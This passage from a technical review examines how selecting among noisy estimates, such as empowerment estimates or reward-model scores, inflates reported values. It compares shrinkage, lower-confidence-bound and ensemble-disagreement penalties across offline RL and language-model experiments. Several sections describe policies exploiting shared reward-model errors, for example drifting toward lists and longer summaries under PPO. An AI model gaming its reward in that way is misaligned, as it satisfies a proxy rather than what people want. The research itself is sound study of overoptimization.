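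The LCB is nearly right on average here, but a penalty of one standard deviation is too small to cover ten options at once. The true value is above the bound 84% of the time for a room chosen in advance, but only 46% of the time for the room the assistant picks. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes the same limitation in a control system, whose bound holds with 99.87% probability for one fixed action but not necessarily for the best of several hundred.

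### One familiar option and one unfamiliar one

The corrections start to change the choice when the noise is unequal. Suppose the assistant knows room A well and room B hardly at all, so the noise is 0.1 bits for A and 1.0 bits for B. True values in both rooms still have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits around a mean of 2 bits.

Each rule gives A and B a score and picks the higher. Let M be an option's average score, let a be the standard deviation of the difference between the scores, and let α = (M_A − M_B)/a. A formula from Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, then gives the average report:

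reported = M_A Φ(α) + M_B Φ(−α) + a φ(α)

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below α, which is also how often the assistant picks A. The true value of the chosen option has a similar formula:

true = m_A Φ(α) + m_B Φ(−α) + (c/a) φ(α)

where m is an option's average true value and c adds up the covariances between each option's score and its true value.

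For greedy selection, the estimates have variances of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so a = √1.51 = 1.229. The averages are equal, so α is 0 and φ(α) is 0.399. The covariance of each estimate with its true value is 0.25, so c is 0.5.

- reported = 2 + 1.229 × 0.399 = 2.49
- true = 2 + (0.5/1.229) × 0.399 = 2.16

Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the average scores to 1.9 and 1.0. This raises α to 0.732, which gives Φ(α) = 0.768 and φ(α) = 0.305.

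- reported = 1.9 × 0.768 + 1.0 × 0.232 + 1.229 × 0.305 = 2.07
- true = 2 + (0.5/1.229) × 0.305 = 2.12

Shrinkage gives A's estimate a weight of 0.25/0.26 = 0.96 and B's 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The posterior means have variances of 0.2404 and 0.0500, so a is 0.5389. With the right prior, c equals a², so the two formulas are identical and give 2 + 0.5389 × 0.3989 = 2.21.

Now suppose that unfamiliar rooms are usually worse, so that B's true value averages 1 bit instead of 2. An assistant that uses shrinkage may or may not account for this. If it still assumes an average of 2 bits for both rooms, it shrinks B's estimates toward 2, and B's average score is 2 + 0.2 × (1 − 2) = 1.8. The table gives the results in bits for both cases.

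| Rule | Both average 2: reported | True | B averages 1: reported | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 2.49 | 2.16 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Soft maximization | 2.25 | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| LCB, one standard deviation | 2.07 | 2.12 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| Shrinkage, right prior | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Shrinkage, assuming 2 for both | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| The same, minus one posterior standard deviation | 1.99 | 2.17 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
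| Always choosing A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best attainable with perfect knowledge | – | 2.28 | – | 2.03 |

When both rooms average 2 bits, greedy selection overestimates the result by 0.33 bits. The LCB rule replaces this with a slight underestimate, but its selections are 0.04 bits less useful than those of greedy selection. Shrinkage also removes the overestimate, and its selections are 0.05 bits more useful. When room B averages 1 bit, the LCB rule gains 0.08 bits over greedy selection, and shrinkage with the right prior gains 0.10. Shrinkage with the wrong prior loses 0.06 bits and overestimates the result by 0.28 bits, so it is worse than no correction on both measures.

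### What decides the order

Suppose the average is 2 bits for both rooms, and the estimates are 2.3 for A and 3.0 for B. Greedy selection takes B. Shrinkage lowers the estimates to 2.29 and 2.20 and takes A. The LCB rule scores them 2.2 and 2.0 and also takes A. Now suppose the estimates are 1.8 for A and 1.9 for B. Shrinkage raises them to 1.81 and 1.98 and takes B, because A is almost certainly below average and B is probably close to it. The LCB rule scores them 1.7 and 0.9 and takes A.

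When B is as good as A on average, the LCB rule picks B only 23% of the time, while greedy selection and shrinkage each pick it half the time. The LCB rule's caution is a mistake in this case, but it helps when B is usually worse. Greedy selection then picks B 21% of the time, the LCB rule 6%, and shrinkage with the right prior 3%. Shrinkage with the wrong prior picks B 36% of the time because it treats B's low estimates as noise.

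The ranking of the corrections therefore depends first on whether noisy options are worse on average, and then on whether the prior reflects this. The LCB rule does better than greedy selection once B averages about 0.21 bits less than A. It never does better than shrinkage with the right prior, because no rule that uses the same estimates can, but it needs no prior, so a wrong one can't harm it.

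An assistant can also combine the two. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) does this by choosing the action with the highest posterior mean minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. In the example, the posterior standard deviations are 0.10 for A and 0.45 for B. Subtracting them after shrinking the estimates toward 2 lowers the true value of the choice by 0.04 bits when that prior is right, but raises it from 1.85 to 1.97 bits when the prior is too optimistic and B really averages 1 bit.

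Soft maximization does badly in both cases. The version in the table adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 2.13 bits, to the difference between the two estimates before picking the higher. When both rooms average 2 bits, this amount of noise halves the overestimate, but it also halves the assistant's gain over the average room, from 0.16 bits to 0.08. Other ways of randomizing on the difference between the estimates also reduce both quantities together, because both are proportional to how steeply the probability of picking A rises with A's lead. Randomizing also ignores that B is noisier than A. When B is usually worse, randomizing sends the person there more often, which loses 0.18 bits.

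### How much to subtract

The LCB rule leaves its user to choose the multiplier, which is the number of standard deviations to subtract. Zero gives greedy selection.

| Multiplier | Both average 2: reported | True | B averages 1: reported | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.12 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
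| 3 | 1.71 | 2.01 | 1.70 | 2.00 |

A multiplier of about 0.75 makes the reported value accurate to within about 0.01 bits in both cases, but no single multiplier gives the best choice in both. When the rooms are equally good on average, any subtraction makes the choice worse. When B averages 1 bit, a multiplier of about 2.2 gives the best choice.

The best multiplier depends on how much of the gap between the estimates is real. The gap has a variance of 1.51, of which 0.5 comes from true differences, so each extra bit of lead in B's estimate predicts only 0.33 bits of true lead on average. If B's true empowerment averages d bits less than A's, B's estimate has to lead by about 2.02d before B is the better choice. The LCB rule requires a lead of 0.9 times the multiplier, because 0.9 is the difference between the two standard deviations. Subtracting one standard deviation is therefore ideal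 if B averages 0.45 bits less than A. Choosing a multiplier means guessing how much worse unfamiliar options are, and shrinkage states the same guess explicitly in its prior.

In the second case, even the best multiplier yields only 2.001 bits, barely more than always choosing A. The LCB rule subtracts a fixed amount from B's score but still weights B's noisy estimate as heavily as A's reliable one. Shrinkage gives B's estimate less weight, so it can still choose B when A looks poor.

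Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that penalizing uncertainty is the wrong approach when a good prior is available. An uncertain option can turn out much better than expected as well as much worse, so avoiding it can cause regret. They judged rules by the 90th percentile of regret, not its average. In their simulations, they found no multiplier at which the LCB method they tested beat choosing the highest posterior mean.

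That method sets its multiplier at √(5d ln(1/δ)), where d is the number of features that describe the options and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Two unrelated options need two features, so with δ at 0.1 the multiplier is 4.8. If the assistant applies this to the posterior standard deviations when both rooms average 2 bits, it picks B about once in a thousand decisions. The average true value of the rooms it picks falls to 2.00 bits, 0.21 bits less than with shrinkage alone.

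A smaller multiplier chosen by trial does less harm. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) tried 1, 5 and 10. Pessimism brought little benefit at 1 and made decisions worse at 10, so the researchers used 5. That 5 multiplies a formula based on sample size, not a standard deviation, so an assistant couldn't copy it. The researchers also chose it using simulations in which they could calculate the true loss.

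Pessimism makes more sense if the aim is to protect the person from a bad outcome, and Petrik and colleagues accept it for that purpose. Suppose the estimates are 2.0 for A and 3.0 for B, which shrink to 2.00 and 2.20. B is better on average, but it has a one in ten chance of a true value below 1.63 bits, compared with 1.87 bits for A. An assistant might reasonably choose A for someone who would suffer badly from a loss of control.

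The calculation also assumes that the assistant chooses once and learns nothing afterwards. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, studied a repeated choice between a known option that pays off half the time and one with no data. Their models' estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for the unknown option, the same ratio as between rooms B and A. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always took the known option. Without a penalty, it briefly tried the unknown option, losing a little when that option was worse and clearly gaining when it was better. If the assistant could learn both rooms' exact values before committing, it would get the best attainable figures in the table, which are higher than shrinkage's by 0.07 bits when the rooms are equally good on average and by 0.02 bits when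 B is usually worse.

### An error that every model shares

So far each estimate's error has been independent noise whose size the assistant knows. Suppose the assistant instead estimates that size from the spread among five models, whose estimates for a room are 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 bits. The average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.57. If all five models were trained on the same data and learned from it that a painted door works, and this adds half a bit to each estimate, the average rises to 2.5 but the standard deviation is still 0.57.

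Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general form. Let each of J models have an error made up of a shared part, c, and an independent part of its own, u. Then:

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Disagreement here is the variance among the models' outputs, which doesn't include their shared error, c. If c and u have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 bits, the average of 100 models has an error of 0.51 bits, but their spread implies only 0.10. Adding models thus shrinks the penalty without removing the shared error. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the outputs alone can't reveal c, because they would be identical if every true value were lower and every model's error higher by the same amount. In an example from *Position* (2025), an ensemble's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty stayed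 low in a region where all its members were systematically wrong.

The next table again uses the case where both rooms average 2 bits, but adds an error of half a bit shared by all the models, first to both rooms and then to A alone. The penalties stay at 0.1 and 1.0 because a shared error doesn't change the spread among the models. Each cell gives the reported value, then the true one.

| Rule | No shared error | Half a bit on both | Half a bit on A only |
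|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 2.49, 2.16 | 2.99, 2.16 | 2.78, 2.15 |
| LCB, one standard deviation | 2.07, 2.12 | 2.57, 2.12 | 2.48, 2.08 |
| Shrinkage toward 2 | 2.21, 2.21 | 2.56, 2.17 | 2.54, 2.14 |

Adding the same error to both rooms' estimates raises the LCB rule's reported value by half a bit but doesn't change its choice. The rule slightly understated the result before, and now overstates it by 0.44 bits. The error does change the choice under shrinkage toward a fixed prior, because shrinkage leaves 0.48 bits of the error in A's estimate and only 0.10 in B's. Ross (2003) shows in *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* that a shared error averaging zero over many homes would leave the LCB rule's average reported value unchanged. But in any one home, the error would still shift the reported value by its full amount.

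An error on A alone is worse for the LCB rule, which gives A only a small penalty because the models agree about it. The rule now picks A 87% of the time instead of 77%, gets a slightly lower true value, and overstates that value by 0.39 bits.

A shared error on B can make the second case look like the first. Suppose B averages 1 bit but every model overestimates it by 1 bit. The estimates then have the same distribution as when both rooms average 2 bits, so each rule chooses B as often as it did there. Greedy selection's true value falls to 1.66 bits, shrinkage toward 2 gets 1.71 and the LCB rule gets 1.89, all worse than always choosing A. The LCB rule loses least only because the error happens to be on the room it already penalizes for noise. With a prior mean of 1 bit for B, shrinkage still gets 2.00 because it gives B's inflated estimate little weight.

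How much error models share varies in practice. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models predict how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions, then compared the predictions with real answers. The models shared 58% of the error variance. About two thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries, much as an equal error on A and B cancels in the LCB rule's choice. The rest varied by country and could distort comparisons without making the models disagree.

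Outside data did reduce the shared error. Zerhoudi measured the models' average bias on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while disagreement among the models did not change.

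## Experiments with penalties for ensemble disagreement

In the worked example, the assistant knew how noisy each estimate was. A neural network usually doesn't report this, so researchers often train several networks for the same job and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. Penalizing disagreement has enabled simulated robots to succeed where they had failed without the penalty, and has helped language models choose better answers. It is much less effective against errors that all the networks share. Some measures of empowerment start out too low in unfamiliar places, so subtracting a penalty there makes the error larger.

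### From several networks to one score

The networks in an ensemble usually share a design and training data, but they differ because each starts from its own random weights and sees the data in its own order. Training brings their outputs closer on inputs similar to the training data. Their outputs tend to differ more on other inputs, so the size of the disagreement is a rough sign of how unfamiliar an input is.

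Suppose five networks estimate a person's empowerment in a workshop at 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 bits, and all five estimate it at 1.7 bits in a kitchen. Four common rules combine the estimates as follows.

| Rule | Workshop | Kitchen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.70 | workshop |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.84 | 1.70 | workshop |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.70 | kitchen |
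| Minimum | 1.20 | 1.70 | kitchen |

The minimum has no multiplier to set, but the number of networks determines how large the penalty is. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, point out that if the networks' outputs are normally distributed, their expected minimum is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0.56 for two networks, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.04 for 500. The optimizer's curse is the same effect in the opposite direction, since the highest estimate among several equally good options is too high by these same multiples on average.

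Even without a penalty, the mean of five networks has less than half the independent noise of a single network. A fair test of a penalty therefore compares the penalized estimate with the plain mean of the same networks.

The networks' scores are also hard to compare when each network adds its own arbitrary constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged, so two reward models can agree on every ranking and still give very different scores, which makes taking the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

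The contrastive estimator of Myers and colleagues also leaves a constant of this kind. Suppose the constants vary between networks with a standard deviation of 2 bits, and the real disagreement is 0.1 bits about one state and 1.0 bits about another. The measured standard deviations are then 2.00 and 2.24 bits, so subtracting one standard deviation penalizes the second state by only 0.23 bits more than the first, instead of 0.9. Subtracting each network's average score over a common set of states would remove the constants, but not the offsets in Song and colleagues' estimator, which can differ from one moment to the next.

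### One estimator to choose, another to evaluate

Double estimation uses one estimator to choose an option and another to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the second estimator's average error on the chosen option is zero. If their errors for each option have a correlation of ρ, the second estimator keeps a fraction ρ of the first's overestimate. With ten equal options and half a bit of noise, the first estimator overstates the chosen option's value by 0.77 bits. A second estimator with a correlation of 0.6 would still overstate it by 0.46 bits.

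Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much independence different kinds of retraining provide. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For each reward model, they took the answer it scored highest from a set and scored that answer with the other models.

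The model that chose the answer gave it the highest score. Models that shared its pretraining scored it lower, and models with different pretraining scored it lower still. Fine-tuning again from the same pretrained model therefore left part of the error in place, and the gap remained at the largest model size. Two models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. The test could not detect an error common to all 25 models.

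Double estimation changes only the reported value, so it doesn't reduce usefulness as long as the first estimator keeps all its data. Some reinforcement learning methods also use it during training, where one network selects the next action and another estimates its value. A later version takes the lower of two networks' estimates, which turns double estimation into a small ensemble penalty.

### Recorded games and simulated robots

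Buckman and colleagues tested their theory of pessimism with a penalty based on counts rather than an ensemble. They considered ensembles poorly justified and wrote that nobody yet knew how to compute a useful uncertainty bound for a neural network. In a gridworld of 64 squares, they could count how often the data included each action in each state and penalize rare combinations. They varied the source of the data from a random player to an optimal one, and the amount from one recorded step to 200,000. As the theory predicted, greedy selection did badly on data from a player who nearly always made the same moves, while the count-based penalty did well whenever the data covered the states that good players visit.

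For four small Atari-like games, where counting is impractical, the researchers used a cruder penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. With this penalty, the method imitated good players and improved somewhat on weaker ones. In Freeway, the penalty clearly made the method less useful: it barely improved on imitation, although greedy selection played almost perfectly on data of intermediate quality. The researchers had set the penalty's strength after light tuning on a different game, and they point out that tuning it properly means trying out policies, which the offline setting forbids. They measured only scores, so it is unclear how much of the overestimate the penalty removed.

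Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied a penalty to a learned world model, which is closer to an assistant's situation. They trained several networks to predict the next state and the reward, then let a simulated robot practise inside the model. Each predicted reward was reduced by a multiple of the model's uncertainty:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods that penalize uncertainty typically measure it by ensemble disagreement. MOPO instead defaults to the largest standard deviation that any one network predicts for the outcome. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classes this as a measure of randomness in the environment. Empowerment is already lower when outcomes are unreliable, so such a penalty would count unreliability twice.

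Yu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on ensemble disagreement, a penalty equal to the model's true error, which they could sometimes get from the simulator, and no penalty. The table gives the average reward earned in the real simulator. For the first two tasks, the data came from robots learning the same task. For the last two, the data showed robots running forward, but the task was to jump or to run at a 30-degree angle.

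| Penalty | Cheetah, running | Walker, walking | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

Both practical penalties were essential in the new tasks but barely changed the running cheetah's average. Penalizing the true error raised that average by 9%, so a penalty could help there, but neither uncertainty estimate was accurate enough to produce that improvement.

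Robots trained with the penalties could still learn behavior beyond their recorded data. With the default penalty, the policy for jumping earned more than twice the 1,809 that the best recorded run would have earned. The ant could also learn to run at 45 degrees, but it failed at 60 and 90.

On D4RL, a standard set of recordings from simulated robots, MOPO beat the same kind of method without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset from a one-legged hopper that mixed expert runs with weaker ones. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert, MOPO scored 23.7, the unpenalized method 56.0, and plain imitation 111.9. The unpenalized method's score varied so much between runs that its lead over MOPO is uncertain, but MOPO clearly did worse than imitation. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often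 fails to reach expert performance when the data contain it. An assistant that learned from recordings of a skilled carer could have the same problem.

### How many critics it took

An and colleagues took the minimum estimate across several critics, networks that estimate the total future reward after an action. A critic learns partly from its own estimate for the next state, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

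The researchers took a standard algorithm with two critics and added more, training every critic toward the lowest value that any of them gave the next state. Across 18 D4RL datasets, the average score rose from 16.2 with two critics to 84.5 with the larger ensembles. Imitation averaged 49.9, and CQL, a leading method that lowers the values of all unrecorded actions, averaged 73.7. On one hopper dataset, adding critics raised the score from 0.8 to 100.3.

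The cheetah needed ten critics and the walker usually 20, but the hopper needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose estimates change in similar ways as the action changes. Suppose three critics agree about a recorded action, but predict that each extra unit of force would add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to the reward. Half a unit beyond the recorded action, their average estimate is 0.5 higher, while their standard deviation is only 0.04. A penalty of three standard deviations would hardly discourage the extra force, whatever its real effect.

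To remedy this, they added a training term that pushes the critics' slopes apart at recorded actions. With it, 50 critics were enough for the hopper, and the overall average was 85.2. The table shows hopper scores with 50 critics at increasing strengths of this term. The "half-trained" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and the "practice" data include everything that policy tried while learning.

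| Strength of the term | Random data | Half-trained | Practice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 100.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 101.6 | 101.0 | 110.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 109.9 |

The penalty for ensemble disagreement kept the policy from failing when the data were narrow, but made it worse when the data were varied or the penalty was too strong. On the practice data, the robot did very well without the penalty and lost four fifths of its score at the highest setting. The researchers tuned the number of critics and the strength of the penalty for these benchmarks, so the averages show what the method can do after tuning. An assistant that cannot try out its policies on people would have to guess both settings.

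Adding critics also hurt CQL, which was already pessimistic. On data from a half-trained hopper agent, its score fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100. When the data were varied, there was sometimes little overestimation to correct. On the full training data of an expert cheetah agent, the original two critics scored 86.8, slightly more than the larger ensemble's 84.5.

In one test, An and colleagues added a direct reward for disagreement among the critics' value estimates for recorded actions, instead of pushing the critics' slopes apart. On expert data for the walker, a weak reward let the estimates grow without limit. A strong reward drove the average estimate down to −929, and the robot scored only 368. With the slope method, the average estimate was 392 and the robot scored 5,236.

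The strong version produced more disagreement everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for the slope method. But its gap between random and recorded actions was only 4.5, while the slope method's was 9.3. A penalty helps by lowering the estimates for unfamiliar options relative to familiar ones, as in the example of rooms A and B. If it lowers both by similar amounts, it turns an overestimate into an underestimate and hardly improves the choice.

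Data from people were harder to learn from. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, the data were 25 human demonstrations totaling about 5,000 steps. The plain minimum over 100 critics scored 9.5, below imitation at 25.8, while the slope method scored 52.1. An assistant that has watched one person for a few days would have similarly little data.

### Choosing answers with learned reward models

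A language model can generate several answers to a prompt and return the one that a reward model scores highest, which is greedy selection with the answers as options. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested penalties on this choice. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth, had it label pairs of answers, and trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

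They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With flipped labels, both a single reward model and the plain mean of five were overoptimized. Beyond some point, searching more answers raised the chosen answer's score but lowered its true quality. Taking the minimum of the five scores or penalizing their variance prevented this. All three ensemble rules raised the final true score above that of a single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

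Those percentages depend on where the reward scale places zero, so direct comparisons are easier to interpret. The next table shows how often each rule's answer beat the answer obtained with a single reward model when labels were flipped. It also covers PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model itself to earn high scores.

| Method and reward-model size | Mean of five | Mean minus half the variance |
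|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500, 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

When the reward models were used to choose among samples, averaging their scores provided most of the benefit, and the penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Under PPO, the penalty added seven or eight percentage points. PPO trains the language model toward whatever the reward models overrate, so it can expose errors that rarely appear in random samples. Disagreement among the five reward models grew about two and a half times when PPO maximized their mean score, but only about 20% when the penalty was included.

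The disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization under PPO but didn't fully prevent it. Coste and colleagues prevented the rest by adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, this second penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the true score. They found little sign that the disagreement penalty could be too strong, since most of the weights they tried worked about equally well. An ensemble of five models was hardly better than an ensemble of four.

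The design favours ensembles because the flipped labels were random, and separate networks tend not to share random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found smaller gains. In a task of summarizing online posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the mean of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models had the same pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean usually made little difference, and using the minimum instead did worse.

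Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that no rule for combining the models could fix. When they trained an assistant model to score well with the ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes favorably. The researchers suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way far from the training data, so their scores differed little even where the error was large.

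The researchers detected less of this decline when the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences than when it was a separate language model not trained on those preferences. Double estimation therefore gives results that are too favourable if the second estimator learned from the same data as the first.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing power that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one model that had three output layers, and policies trained against each with PPO reached similar true scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built from small trainable add-ons resisted overoptimization better than ensembles of output layers. In both designs, the ensemble members share a single pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found to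 be a source of shared errors.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) proves that with an imperfect reward model, taking the top-scored of N answers can do worse as N grows. It proposes a pessimistic alternative that limits this harm without measuring disagreement. The method accepts answers at random, with odds that rise with the score but stay tied to how likely the language model was to produce each answer. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The method works because the reward model is assumed to be accurate on average over the language model's own answers, so large errors can occur only on rare ones. Ordinary soft maximization does not account for how familiar an option is, which is why it did badly in the worked example.

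### When the learned measure starts too low

In all these experiments, the danger was a score that was too high. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse et al., 2021) addresses scores that are too low, in a measure closely related to empowerment. The agent learns a set of skills, each a different way of behaving, and a decoder guesses from the state which skill the agent is using. The agent earns a reward when the decoder guesses well. This reward estimates the information that the skill carries about the state, so it has the same form as empowerment, with skills in place of actions.

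Suppose an agent has four skills, and two of them lead equally often to a room it has just discovered. Reaching the room narrows the four skills to two, so the reward should be 1 bit. But an untrained decoder gives all four skills the same probability there, so the reward is zero. The agent then has little reason to return, and the decoder never gets the data it needs to learn which skills lead to the room.

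Strouse and colleagues trained an ensemble of decoders and added a bonus for their disagreement. The bonus is the entropy of the decoders' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one decoder assigns all its probability to the first skill and another assigns all of it to the second, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the bonus is 1 bit. After more visits, both decoders learn to assign equal probability to the two skills, so the bonus disappears and the ordinary reward is the correct 1 bit. With this bonus, agents learned more skills in a gridworld and across 57 Atari games.

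The same spread can therefore accompany errors in opposite directions. In the hallway with four reliable doors, a half-trained decoder gives the right door a probability of 0.7 and so estimates 1.49 bits instead of 2. If an ensemble of such decoders has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, subtracting it lowers the estimate to 1.19. An assistant comparing this hallway with a kitchen known to offer 1.3 bits would then choose the kitchen and lose 0.7 bits, whereas it would have chosen correctly without the penalty. For the five dead buttons, each pressed twice, counting gave an average estimate of 0.69 bits when the true value is zero. Subtracting the same 0.3 bits there would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

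An assistant should therefore correct the average error first. It should lower estimates that come from counting or from a decoder scored on its own training data, and raise estimates from a decoder scored on fresh data in states the decoder has hardly seen. Whether to penalize the remaining uncertainty is a separate decision that depends partly on whether the assistant can still learn.

In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) first let a simulated robot arm play freely, seeking out situations where an ensemble of world models disagreed, and trained the models on what happened. The arm later used those models to stack and throw objects, with no reward for disagreement. An assistant could follow the same order by seeking out disagreement in a simulator, or by testing harmless things such as whether a door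 opens, and then dropping that reward before making choices that a person has to live with.

### From these tasks to empowerment

The experiments on choosing among sampled answers most closely match an assistant that lists its possible actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. In those experiments, averaging several networks without a penalty gave most of the improvement. Averaging reduces the assistant's usefulness only a little, because it does not systematically avoid unfamiliar options. The much larger gains with critics depended on errors that feed back into training. A one-step empowerment estimate has no such feedback, and its upper bound prevents the runaway values that the critics produced.

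The loop returns when a policy learns from empowerment as a reward, as in the method of Myers and colleagues. The assistant then has two sources of error, the empowerment estimate and the critic that adds it up over time. An ensemble of critics would guard only against the critic's errors. If all the critics learn from the same inflated empowerment estimates, they will agree on inflated totals, so the penalty also has to use an ensemble of empowerment estimators.

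Empowerment networks would probably share errors too. Several reward models came to favour lists, and empowerment networks trained on the same few households could all overrate long menus. Networks trained on different people, or with different assumptions about how people act, would be more likely to disagree about the value of long menus than networks that differ only in their random seeds.

The way researchers tuned these methods does not carry over to human empowerment. They could check the robot's score or a stand-in for the true value, so they could tell when a penalty was too weak or too strong. An assistant never observes a person's empowerment, so its designers would have to tune the penalty in small simulated rooms where they know the true values. By leaving data from some rooms out of training, they could learn whether the estimator overestimates or underestimates empowerment in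 unfamiliar places, and whether the ensemble's disagreement grows with its error.

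## Trials of assistants that maximize human empowerment

Nobody appears to have tested shrinkage, a lower confidence bound or an ensemble penalty on estimates of human empowerment. Researchers have built assistants to increase people's empowerment, and some have helped real people land a simulated spacecraft or write code. But none of the trials compared the estimated empowerment of the assistant's choices with the true value, so it is unknown how much selection inflated the estimates. The designers used weights, thresholds and random choice to limit how strongly their assistants pursued high estimates.

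### Landing a spacecraft

In the spacecraft trial, *AvE* scored each state by the variance of the lander's final positions over 10 random sequences of actions.

The researchers note that this shortcut assumes the noise is weak and uniform everywhere. Suppose the person's actions add a variance of 4 to their final position in a calm place, and random disturbance adds 1. In a windy place, the actions add 1 and the wind adds 9. The assistant prefers the windy place because the total variance there is 10, compared with 5 in the calm place. But if everything is normally distributed, the actions carry only 0.08 bits of information about the final position in the windy place, compared with 1.16 bits in the calm one.

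Ten sequences also give a noisy estimate. If an assistant estimated the variance once for each of ten equally good states, with normally distributed positions in one dimension, the highest estimate would be about 80% too high on average. Training averages over many visits to similar states, which should cancel much of this sampling error but would not cancel the error caused by wind.

In a gridworld experiment, an assistant that moved blocks to free a simulated person helped less effectively with the shortcut than with a closer estimate of empowerment, the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 simulated sequences. When the person was trapped in a corner, all 100 trials succeeded with the closer estimate, in 5.24 steps on average. With the shortcut, 99 succeeded, in 8.79 steps on average, and the assistant blocked the goal in the other trial. When the person was trapped in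 the centre, every trial succeeded with both estimates, but the average was 4.80 steps with the closer estimate and 6.71 with the shortcut. These differences combine every kind of error in the shortcut, so they don't isolate the optimizer's curse.

In the spacecraft trial, the person and the assistant controlled the same lander, and the assistant could not see the landing site. It learned from

reward = task reward + c × estimated empowerment

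where the task reward was for landing at the site. The researchers tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and found that 0.001 gave the most landings. Empowerment helped most with a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time. This pilot landed 8.5% of the time with an assistant trained without empowerment and 30.7% with one trained with it. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the bonus made almost no difference.

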